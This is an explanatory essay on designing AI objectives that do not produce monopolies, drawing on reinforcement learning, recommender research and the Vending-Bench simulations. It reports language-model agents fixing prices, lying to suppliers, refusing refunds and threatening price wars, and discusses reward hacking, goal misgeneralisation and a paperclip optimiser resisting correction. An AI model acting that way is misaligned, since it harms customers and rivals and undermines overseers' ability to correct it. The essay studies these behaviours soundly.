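# Designing AI objectives that do not lead to monopoly

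## What an objective function is, and what counts as a monopolising outcome

An objective function is a rule that scores outcomes, and an optimiser is a system that chooses its actions by how well they score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell observe in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) that almost any autonomous AI system combines the two. A retailer may set its pricing software to maximise profit, and a video site may set its ranking software to maximise clicks. These are easy to measure, but some ways of raising them end with a single seller, supplier or holder of power that nobody can dislodge. In simulated markets, for instance, language models told to maximise profit have settled on high prices. Whether an objective leads to a monopolising outcome depends a good deal on its design. This question has no literature of its own, and the relevant results come from reinforcement learning, game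 theory, resource economics and AI safety.

### Objective, policy and discounted reward

The exact terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a single number as a reward, after which the surroundings change. The reward function sets the reward for each action in each state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. For a pricing program, it could be as simple as "charge one cent less than the cheapest rival". The best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards.

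Usually a later reward weighs less in that sum than an early one. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one period later and so on, the discounted sum is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each period of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. A reward of 100 due in ten periods is therefore worth 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35, at a discount factor of 0.9, and about 90 at 0.99. Take a seller that can give up 50 today in order to collect 100 in ten periods, say by undercutting a rival until the rival closes. At 0.9 the sacrifice scores badly and the seller leaves the rival alone. At 0.99 it pays.

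An optimiser with a discount factor γ near 0 is myopic, and one with a factor near 1 is patient. Murphy illustrates the difference with an agent on a short line of cells with a reward at one end. When γ is 0, the agent has no guidance except in the cell next to the reward. At 0.9 it takes the shortest path, and at exactly 1 it has no reason to prefer the shortest path to a longer one. A factor below 1 also keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction will end at the next step, so the agent can expect about 1/(1 − γ) more steps, which is ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. Whether an objective is short-sighted therefore depends on the length of each step as well as on γ. With a factor of 0.99, a program that resets its prices every minute looks less than two hours ahead, while one that resets them monthly looks more than eight years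 ahead.

Rewards can also be added up in other ways, such as the total over a fixed episode or the average per period over an unlimited run. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) brings these and the discounted sum under one general formula, in which the discount may differ from one transition to the next. All of these methods produce a single number, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a scalar reward presupposes that any two outcomes can be placed on a common scale. A designer who holds that no amount of profit makes up for the loss of the last competitor must either approximate this view with a very large penalty in the reward or impose it as a constraint outside the reward.

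### Three forms of monopolising outcome

A monopolising outcome is a state in which one party holds so much of a market, a resource or power that others can no longer replace or correct it. A cartel that acts as one seller counts as one party. Size alone is not enough, so a shop with 90% of the local trade is not a monopoly in this sense if a competitor could open across the street as soon as it overcharged.

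High prices are the most familiar form of monopolising outcome. Suppose that buyers take 100 − p units of a good when its price is p, and that each unit costs 20 to make. Competition pushes the price down towards 20, where buyers take 80 units. A single seller earns most at a price of 60, where it sells 40 units and makes a profit of 1,600. The buyers' benefit from the trade (what the good is worth to them, less what they pay) falls from 3,200 to 800. An objective that counts only the seller's profit is highest at that price and leaves out the 2,400 that buyers lose. Two sellers that both hold the price at 60 can share the same 1,600. Rivals are colluding when they keep prices above the competitive level, with or without an explicit agreement, and this can happen without a programmer asking for it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which discusses AI systems in general,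 points out that collusion may follow when each system pursues its own objective capably.

Alternative suppliers can also disappear while prices stay low. Every supplier has a viability threshold, the minimum income or attention it needs to stay in the market. A system that sends each order to the current best offer may leave the other suppliers below their thresholds. Customers then lose their fallback, which a price index does not measure, and they don't notice until the remaining supplier fails or raises its price.

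Power over people or resources can become concentrated without a market. Bostrom (2003), *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical paper about machines that far surpass the best human minds, describes the extreme case. Bostrom thinks it quite possible that the first such machine would be unrivalled, able to bring about almost any outcome and to block any attempt to stop it. Humans could also hold this power, and Bostrom warns of developers who build a system to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that existing concentration makes matters worse, because in a strict hierarchy a system that can influence the leaders doesn't need to influence anyone else. These are arguments about machines that did not exist when Bostrom wrote, so they don't have the same standing as a calculated price.

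One form of monopoly can occur without the others. A cartel may charge a high price while all its members are financially healthy, and a sole surviving supplier may charge almost nothing. Changing an objective to prevent collusion may not protect suppliers or the balance of power, so the claim that an objective "avoids monopoly" means little unless its author specifies which form.

### Narrow objectives and short objectives

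People often complain that AI systems in business maximise a short-run good. This complaint combines two faults. An objective is narrow if it leaves out things that matter, and short if it leaves out later periods. The faults often occur together, because what is easy to measure can usually be measured soon. *What failure looks like*, an essay on how AI could go wrong gradually, contrasts persuading someone to vote for a candidate with helping them work out whether they should. Trial and error works for persuasion, because each attempt soon yields a result, but it does little to improve the voter's own judgement. The essay treats profit in the same way, as a proxy for value to consumers that works for a while. It predicts that under strong enough optimisation, profit will come mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. The essay offers no data for this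 forecast.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a narrow objective mathematically. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the optimiser's objective includes only some. If the optimisation settles to a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could raise its score by reducing that attribute further and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective, so the optimisation would not have settled.

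"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to no more than 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective counts only revenue and quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, the optimiser ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. Its own score rises from 10 to 14.1, while overall value falls from 20 to 14.1. For the harm to be unlimited, the omitted attributes must also be able to fall far enough, and no other good can be able to grow without limit and make up for the loss. The damage comes from omitting attributes rather than from discounting the future, since the model has no discount factor, and it is greatest when the optimiser has had enough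 time to finish.

Bostrom's best-known example has the same structure and fully meets the definition of a monopolising outcome. A superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns first the whole earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Murphy uses the example as a textbook case of a misspecified reward, in which the user forgot constraints such as not killing people. It also depends on a very long horizon. An optimiser that scored only this afternoon's paperclips would use the wire already in the building. Taking over the earth's resources is slow, and it scores well only because the objective gives weight to paperclips in the distant future. A longer horizon would give the system stronger reasons to seize resources without making it care about anything else. Bostrom also argues that the system would not accept a later correction,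 because it would judge any proposed change of goal by its current goal, and the change would mean fewer paperclips.

An objective can also cover many interests but only a short period. A planner that weighs the welfare of every living person, but only for this year, has reason to empty a fishery that a more patient planner would spare. A longer horizon helps with this problem, but narrow objectives need a different remedy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two: an objective that refers to the whole state of the world, and a human who revises the objective at regular intervals.

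### The written objective and the learned goal

Everything so far assumes that the system maximises the formula its designer wrote. But designers of modern AI seldom install a goal directly. They use the formula to score behaviour during training, and the training process keeps whatever scores well. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) therefore separates two problems. The formula can be a proxy that fails to capture what people want, and even if the scoring is perfect, a system can score well for the wrong reason. For example, if every maze in training has a green arrow at its exit, the system may learn to find green arrows instead of exits, and it will then go to the arrow in a maze where the exit is elsewhere.

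Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The system stays skilled in a new situation but uses that skill to pursue an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that is closely relevant to the exhaustion of a market. An agent earns reward by chopping trees in a small grid, and trees grow back faster when more of them remain. The agent learns continuously and the world never resets, so the best policy is to chop slowly when trees are scarce. At first the agent was so clumsy that any improvement in chopping raised its reward. Once skilled, it chopped regardless of how few trees were left, and in most of the 256 parallel copies of the grid it cleared them all. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop more slowly and keep six to nine trees standing. When Shah and colleagues set the regrowth rate of a cleared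 grid to zero, the trees never came back.

Nothing was wrong with the reward, and the agent did learn the right policy where regrowth allowed it. But slow learning still matters if the loss it causes is permanent. If the trees were small suppliers, a designer would have the same reason to worry about what the system does while it is still learning.

The length of training episodes matters separately from the horizon in the formula. In another grid, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting apples and penalised it for colliding with monsters, but it could pick up shields for protection. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always about, kept gathering shields in 200-step episodes after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the general result that training in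 an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may, but need not, produce the wrong one. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports the same fault in language models. When the right answer was always in position A during training, the models learned the position, even though the reward was accurate. Further training on unbiased questions reversed this, though unevenly.

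Training an agent on a new objective does not erase what it learned from an old one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in eight-by-eight mazes, most of them on one target and then on another, and tested each with 276 pairs of objects. A simple ranking of the objects predicted the more common choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Features of the first target continued to attract the agents after the second round of training, even when the second target lacked them. Results from such small mazes do not establish whether larger systems behave the same way, but if they do, a pricing agent that first learned to win market share could keep some of that tendency after retraining on a less aggressive objective.

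*What failure looks like* argues that a policy which seeks influence will score well on almost any training objective, because good performance is a way to gain influence. Such a policy therefore can't be distinguished from the intended one by its score alone. The essay leaves open how often training produces such policies, and Carlsmith likewise calls it an open empirical question how often systems learn the wrong goals. A proof that some formula avoids a monopolising outcome therefore applies only to a system that actually maximises the formula. Someone still has to test how a trained system behaves in situations unlike those in training.

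The designer chooses the formula and can adjust which goods and whose interests it counts, how far into the future it extends, how it treats ruin or survival, and whether further gains keep adding to the score at the same rate. The designer can also include a term for the power that other people hold. Carlsmith discusses some changes of this kind, such as short horizons, penalties for high-impact actions and objectives that benefit less from extra resources, and warns that imperfect proxies and wrongly learned goals can undermine all of them.

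## Language models told to maximise profit

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take instructions in ordinary words, so a business can tell one to maximise profit without writing a formula. The model receives this instruction after training, rather than as a reward during it, so its response depends on what it has already learned. In the best-known test of this kind, language models run a simulated vending machine business and are told to make as much money as they can. Several of them fixed prices with their rivals.

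### The vending machine test

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark created by Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, only the bank balance at the end counts. Andon Labs instructs the model to do "whatever it takes" to maximise that balance. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

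This objective is narrow and counts only what happens before the year ends. A dollar earned in the first week counts as much as one earned in the last. Refusing a refund therefore raises the score by the full amount of the refund, even if the customer stays away the following year.

In the multi-player version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods, transfer money and report rivals for unfair behaviour. They know that their rivals are AI systems, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that Arena customers almost always pick the cheapest option. A small price cut can therefore take most of a rival's sales, which makes an agreement not to cut prices valuable. Balances from the two versions are not comparable, because a model in the single-player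 version does not compete for customers.

### Price agreements and broken truces

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, drew attention to the benchmark in February 2026. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives its single-player balance as $8,017, against $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Claude World, a site about Anthropic's products, reports that in the Arena Opus 4.6 got all three competitors to agree to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. TechRadar mentions only one rival and only the water. Opus 4.6 also falsely told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, and obtained a 40% discount. Andon Labs later reported price cartels, false promises of refunds and the use of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices across Opus 4.6 and two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and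 Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with much cleaner methods. It paid every refund, while Opus 4.7 paid none, and the competing offers it cited to suppliers were real. Andon Labs found that GPT-5.5 took part in price cartels, though people sometimes describe its win as free of collusion. It didn't turn down every invitation to collude until a later round, in June.

Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8 in May 2026. The model fixed prices less often than earlier Anthropic models, and Andon Labs found none of their deception or power-seeking. But in one run it wrote in its reasoning that the rules did not forbid price coordination, accepted a rival's proposal and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened other sellers with a price war if they abandoned the agreed price.

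Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7 in both versions, but its milder conduct explains little of the gap. Andon Labs found that it also made a series of ordinary business mistakes. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left the machine mostly empty, and in the Arena it kept the price of Coke well above its rivals' even after sales had stopped. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, which is the only one of these mistakes plausibly linked to honesty. Its results improved considerably when Andon Labs reduced how much the model reasoned.

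Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (9 June 2026) reports that the earlier conduct partly returned. In one instance, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The plan aimed at a different form of monopoly from a cartel. The competitor would have kept its machine and customers, but Fable 5 could have dictated its prices.

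Fable 5 also competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five Arena runs, and only Fable 5 proposed collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Despite starting cartels, Fable 5 finished with less money than either of the others.

Five runs is a small sample, so Andon Labs compared the two Anthropic models in a separate set of internal business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large would arise about 10% of the time by Fisher's exact test, so the evidence for a difference is only suggestive. Part of the gap may come from Fable 5 sending roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, but the share of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than twice as high.

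On 24 July Andon Labs ran an Arena round with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each model was paying $1.50 a bottle for the drinks it sold. According to Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, Sol persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once they had agreed.

The cut was attractive because it could win the other sellers' customers. Suppose three sellers charge $2.15 and share 300 customers equally. Each earns 65 cents on 100 bottles, or $65. If one seller cuts its price to $2.14 and gets all the customers, it earns 64 cents on 300 bottles, or $192. That gain lasts only until the others respond. Whether the prospect of a response keeps sellers to an agreement depends on how much they value future profits.

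Performance Golf's *AI Models Exhibit Ruthless Behavior in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), a machine-generated news summary, attributes eleven broken truces to Opus 5, two to Sol and one to Kimi K3. Breaking the truces was dishonest towards the other sellers, but buyers benefit when a price floor is broken. A model that kept every promise to a cartel would do better on a count of lies but do more harm to customers.

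Sol finished the round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both give Opus 5's balance against competitors as $11,182, but this is its average over five single-player runs.

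### How much the instruction explains

The models in these rounds behaved differently under the same instruction, so telling a model to maximise profit does not by itself produce a cartel. The instruction leaves open which methods are acceptable, and the models' different choices most likely come from their training. Andon Labs suggests that models misbehave when their training environments have rewarded misbehaviour. This is a conjecture, because Andon Labs compared finished models and did not vary their training.

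The final balances also do not explain all of the misconduct. Andon Labs checked whether misconduct paid and found that lying to suppliers led to worse deals than honest negotiation, and that refusing refunds added only about $424. Opus 4.7 nevertheless lied throughout the simulation. This suggests that the lying came from a general tendency the model already had, rather than from a search for the highest balance. However, the check covered refunds and supplier negotiations, not price-fixing, which may well pay better.

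In its written reasoning, Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, rejected collusion because integrity mattered more than short-term gains. When Opus 4.8 declined, it usually mentioned the risk of punishment. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Written reasoning does not always show why a model acts as it does. But if Opus 4.8 does decline because of the risk of punishment, it should decline less often when punishment is unlikely.

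The Arena is such a place, because sellers can report one another but a cartel faces no court. Opus 4.8 concluded that the Arena's rules allow price coordination. The models also often recognised that they were in a simulation, and in one case Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. The frequency of cartels in the Arena is therefore a poor estimate of how often the same models would fix prices for a real company. They might behave better with real customers, or they might collude in ways that are harder to notice. But TechFeed reports that Anthropic had presented Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models, so good results in a developer's own tests don't guarantee good conduct in a competitive market.

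Andon Labs varied the model and kept the wording fixed. To isolate the effect of the wording, Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested different wordings on a single model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Garra repeated an earlier experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which two copies of a language model set prices for competing products over 300 periods. The sellers see each other's past prices but can't exchange messages. Each unit costs 1 to make. If each seller chose its most profitable price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.93.

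Both prompts told the model to maximise long-run profit. The first added that it should not take actions that undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Neither mentioned collusion. In 21 runs with each prompt, prices ended above the competitive level of 1.47 in 76% of runs with the first and 29% with the second. The models' written plans also treated a price war as something to avoid more often under the first prompt.

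A designer could therefore lower prices in this market by changing one sentence of the prompt, while keeping the profit objective. The effect also depends on the model. GPT-4, which Fish and colleagues used, set prices above the competitive level under both prompts and often came close to monopoly profits under the first. Prompt wording is also unreliable protection because the firm that profits from high prices usually writes the prompt.

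### A written ban and enforced sanctions

The obvious remedy is to add a rule against collusion to the instruction. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026) compared such a rule with one backed by fines. The experiment used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms sell the same two goods, and each has lower costs for one of them. The firms can't communicate, but they see the results of the last 30 rounds and keep notes for themselves. Lin and colleagues (2024) had already found that language models tended to divide this market, with each firm taking over the good it could make more cheaply.

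In that earlier study, the price of each good is 100 minus half of its total output, and a unit costs 40 for one firm and 50 for the other. If each firm produces the amount that is best for it given the other's output, the price is about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round from the two goods together. If the firms divide the market perfectly, so that each produces 60 units of only the good it can make for 40, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm about 356 more per round.

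For a sanction to deter this, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the gain:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, S is the loss the sanction causes, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. The lowest fine in the experiment was 630, or 35% of a round's profit of 1,800. A single fine of 630 would be enough if the probability of receiving it were at least 56%. The highest fine was the whole profit, so a probability of 20% would be enough.

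Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and against one another. They ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts banned collusion and market division. In the third, a separate program checked the firms' output for signs of a divided market and issued warnings, then fines, then temporary suspensions. It also told the firms every round whether they were in good standing.

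Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with sanctions. The sanctions reduced average collusion in all six combinations of models. With the ban, average collusion fell for Grok-4 Fast but rose for GPT-5 Mini, from 2.93 to 3.60 on a scale where 4 is severe.

These results support sanctions over a bare prohibition, with some reservations. Firms under sanctions also received a new notice every round, while the ban was a fixed text, so part of the improvement could come from the reminders. The enforcement program monitored concentration and specialisation, and the researchers used both to measure collusion. Firms that learned to stay below the program's thresholds would therefore automatically look less collusive. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could game fixed thresholds. The models also reduced their collusion under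 repeated punishment rather than avoiding it from the start. The program imposed 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one sanction.

The scale also measures how completely the firms divide the market rather than how much buyers pay. Lin and colleagues often saw one firm produce about 80 units of a good and the other about 5. With the price formula above, 85 units sell at 57.50 each, less than the competitive benchmark of about 63. Yet a division this uneven counts as severe on the scale. Buyers pay a low price but depend on one supplier for each good. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that sanctions preserve a second supplier than that they lower prices.

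### Hidden penalties and a third seller

Garra's study measures prices directly. After establishing the effect of the two prompts, Garra tried three ways to lower prices. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second was a penalty deducted from profits, based on the economist Joseph Harrington's model of cartels under antitrust enforcement. In that model, a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. Garra's penalty likewise grew as overcharging continued. Garra showed the language models only their reduced profits, not the formula. The third measure was a new seller that chose its prices at random around 1.47.

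The table shows the results on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Each figure is an average of seven runs. For the market with a third seller, Garra used a lower competitive price of about 1.38.

| Measure | Index, first prompt | Index, second prompt | Runs above the competitive price, first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.24 | −0.04 | 6 of 7 |
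| Penalty on overcharging | 0.08 | −0.09 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

The warning had more effect here than the written ban had in the Cournot market, although most runs under the first prompt still ended above the competitive price. The penalty brought prices closest to the competitive level. In the last 50 periods, it took less than 5% of the firms' profits on average under the first prompt. Garra found no clear sign in the models' plans that they had recognised a regulator, and they appear to have responded only to the lower profits. A penalty of this kind changes what the objective measures, so a model that maximises profit has a reason to keep its price down.

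Garra calls the results exploratory because they come from a single model and seven runs for each prompt. The penalty requires knowing the competitive price, which Garra could calculate from the simulation's demand formula. A regulator of a real market would have to estimate that price, and would sometimes penalise firms that had raised their prices only because their costs had risen.

Adding the third seller lowered prices the most, even though that seller did not try to undercut anyone. Part of the drop is ordinary competition, since three sellers share the customers that two had before. It may also be harder for two firms to hold a high price when a third ignores their prices when setting its own. Prices fell below the competitive benchmark, which Garra does not regard as an ideal target, because sellers under that much pressure may be charging too little. This measure did not change the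 objective or the instruction, but it requires a competitor that can afford to stay in the market.

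## Short-run matching and the loss of competing suppliers

A supplier can stay in a market only if enough customers reach it, and on many online platforms software decides which suppliers each customer sees. A recommender system chooses the videos, products or job adverts to show each user, usually by predicting what that user will like best. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, observe that most recommenders in use make each choice without considering its effect on anyone else. Such a system can give every user the best match available now and still leave them all with one supplier later, because the others reached too few customers to stay in the market.

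Suppose a platform has ten users and two suppliers, A and B. A supplier leaves for good after any period in which it gets fewer than four users. Seven users get a benefit of 10 from A and 9 from B. The other three get 10 from B and only 2 from A. If the platform gives everyone their best match, the total benefit in the first period is 100. But B had only three users, so it leaves, and everyone has to use A. The seven still get 10 each and the three now get 2 each, for a total of 76 in every later period. If the platform instead sends one of the seven to B in each period, both suppliers stay and the total is 99 every period.

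After two periods, the second policy leads by 198 to 176. It gives up 1 now to gain 23 in each later period, so even a platform with a discount factor of 0.05 would prefer it. Best matching therefore fails here mainly because it treats the list of suppliers as fixed. A very patient platform that made the same assumption would expect 100 in every period and still lose B. The objective has to count later periods, and the platform also has to predict that B will leave.

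The seven users can share the loss by taking turns. Each then goes to B in one period out of seven and loses 1/7 per period on average.

### Matching with viability thresholds

*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) presents a general model of this problem. The model divides time into epochs of equal length. During each epoch, users send queries, and the platform matches each query q to a supplier c, which gives the user a reward r(q,c). The reward is larger when the supplier's content is closer to what the user wants. Each supplier has a viability threshold, ν(c), which is the minimum engagement it needs per epoch, measured in views, time spent or some other way. A supplier that falls short leaves at the end of the epoch and never returns.

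The objective is the users' total utility per epoch, averaged over an unlimited run. Since suppliers only leave and never arrive, the set of suppliers must eventually stop shrinking. The long-run average depends on how well this final set, the equilibrium, serves users. Mladenov and colleagues show that the platform can find the best equilibrium by solving a matching problem for a single epoch. In its simplest form, the problem is to maximise

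Σ n(q) · x(q,c) · r(q,c), summed over all queries and suppliers,

subject to three constraints:

- Σ x(q,c) = 1 for every query q, summed over suppliers
- x(q,c) ≤ y(c) for every query and supplier
- Σ n(q) · x(q,c) ≥ ν(c) · y(c) for every supplier c, summed over queries

n(q) is the expected number of queries of type q, x(q,c) is the share of them that the platform sends to supplier c, and y(c) is 1 if the platform keeps supplier c and 0 otherwise. The constraints require the platform to answer every query, to send nothing to suppliers it has dropped, and to give each remaining supplier at least its threshold. In the ten-user example, the best solution with both suppliers scores 99 and the best with A alone scores 76. Best matching would score 100, but it breaks the third constraint because B would receive three users and needs four.

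The platform can repeat this matching in every epoch because it relies only on suppliers that will stay. Another policy may do better for a while, as best matching does in the first period, but a temporary gain does not change the average over an unlimited run. The argument assumes that each type of query arrives exactly as often as expected, which is roughly true for a platform with very many users.

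Deciding which suppliers to keep is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Mladenov and colleagues prove that adding suppliers one at a time, choosing the most useful one each time, guarantees at least 1/e (about 37%) of the best possible welfare. In their experiments, they used a faster method that first allows suppliers to be partly kept, then rounds the result so that each is either kept or dropped.

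This objective counts only what users get and doesn't reward variety or fairness to suppliers, yet it preserves suppliers that best matching would lose. B receives a fourth user because its three regular users would otherwise lose 8 each. A supplier that nobody would miss receives no help. Helping one supplier may mean helping another. In an example with three suppliers that need two users each, the platform moves a user from the second supplier to the third, which leaves the second short, so it also moves a user from the first to the second. The two users who move lose very little, and a third user keeps the only supplier that suits them.

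Mladenov and colleagues compared long-run matching with best matching in a simulator. In their artificial data, users and suppliers are points on a map of topics, and a user's reward is minus the distance to the supplier, so the highest possible reward is 0. All topics are equally popular in the even version, while in the skewed version some topics draw many users and others have a small, loyal audience.

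| Topics | Policy | Average user welfare | Suppliers remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Best matching | −2.41 | 43.8 |
| Even | Long-run matching | −1.23 | 48.0 |
| Skewed | Best matching | −5.68 | 34.4 |
| Skewed | Long-run matching | −3.40 | 42.0 |

Long-run matching removed about half of the shortfall when topics were equally popular and 40% when some were more popular than others. It also did better in simulations that took users' tastes from real film ratings and Twitter follows. But Mladenov and colleagues chose the viability thresholds themselves and gave every supplier the same one, so the results do not show how much a real platform loses through best matching.

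Some of the best-served users were worse off under long-run matching. In one small example, the policy that maximises total welfare raises the total by a tiny amount, ε, while one user loses 8ε. A designer who objects can penalise the largest individual loss in the objective. Users also sacrifice less when each further recommendation is worth less to them. When each recommendation in an epoch counted for a tenth of the one before it, about 47 suppliers survived, against 34 when all counted equally.

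### Growing and shrinking platforms

A fixed threshold is a simplification. People who make videos may post less before they stop altogether, and a platform with fewer good videos may also lose viewers. Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025), in *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*, model these gradual changes on both sides. Each group of viewers or suppliers moves part of the way towards a target size in each period:

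next size = (1 − η) × current size + η × target size

where η (eta) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed. The target for a group of suppliers rises with the exposure they receive, and the target for a group of viewers rises with their satisfaction. Viewers also get better recommendations from a larger group of suppliers, because the platform has more to choose from.

Kiyohara and colleagues divide the loss from a poor policy into two parts. Policy regret arises when users don't get the best match available now, and population regret arises when the platform has fewer viewers and suppliers than it could have had. Their greedy policy, which always picks the best current match, minimises policy regret but ignores population regret. In a simulation with 20 groups of viewers and 20 of suppliers, it concentrated exposure so heavily that it eventually did worse than recommending suppliers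 at random.

The proposed alternative is a look-ahead policy. For each possible set of recommendations, it calculates the groups' target sizes and how well the platform could serve viewers at those sizes. It then chooses the set with the highest result. The platform can also mix this policy with the greedy one. If the platform does not know how people respond to exposure and satisfaction, it first runs a partly random policy, records how the groups change, and fits curves to the data.

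The look-ahead policy clearly beat the greedy one on artificial data, but it did only about as well when Kiyohara and colleagues used KuaiRec, a record of how long 1,411 viewers watched 3,326 videos. In that test, the greedy policy beat random recommendation, and a mixture with 60% of the weight on look-ahead did best. Only the viewers' tastes came from real data, while the growth and decline of the groups was simulated. The evidence that greedy policies do serious damage is therefore mostly theoretical.

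Kiyohara and colleagues prove that greedy matching is optimal when growth is linear and adding suppliers improves every group at the same rate. It can fail when groups differ, for instance when a small group is mediocre but would become excellent with a larger audience.

The danger is greater if users leave permanently too. *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that in the worst case greedy matching achieves none of the long-run engagement that a forward-looking policy could. It also proves that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best result is NP-hard. One of its practical methods, which performed well in simulations, begins with the suppliers that have the fewest potential users, since these are the hardest to keep.

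### Live tests

Kuaishou, a Chinese technology company, has deployed a system, DualRec, that deliberately gives some exposure to neglected suppliers. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on Kwai, a short-video platform with over 100 million users. For each new video, DualRec looks for 200 users who are likely to respond in ways the creator will notice, such as likes and comments. These recommendations make up 2% of all exposures. In a 21-day test, the number of creators posting each day rose gradually and ended 2.9% higher than under the previous system, which already favoured new videos. The company reports that user activity and watch time did not fall, but gives no figures.

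The first version of DualRec also raised the number of new videos reaching 10,000 exposures by 8.4%. DualRec itself supplies only 200 of a video's exposures, so the ordinary recommender must have gone on to recommend more of these videos. Some neglected suppliers evidently had an audience that best matching had missed. But DualRec is designed to please creators, and the test did not measure whether users benefited from keeping those creators.

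*User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) comes closer to such a measure. It reports a three-week live test of a recommender designed for user welfare, in which the main measure of user engagement rose by 1.13%. Daily activity rose by 0.17% among creators with more than 1,000 followers and by 0.06% among smaller creators. The effect on the more popular creators went from −0.2% in the first week to 0.48% in the third, which suggests that three weeks is too short to judge how suppliers respond.

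Supplier loss is also difficult to test. An ordinary experiment tries a new policy on half of a platform's users, but both halves share the same suppliers. A supplier that survives because of one half remains available to the other, so the experiment underestimates the difference. Kuaishou therefore divided creators as well as users and showed each group of users only its own group of creators. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) shows that this separation reduces engagement, because users in a small test group have fewer creators to choose from. On average, engagement falls by the same proportion for creators as for users.

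### Unknown and exaggerated needs

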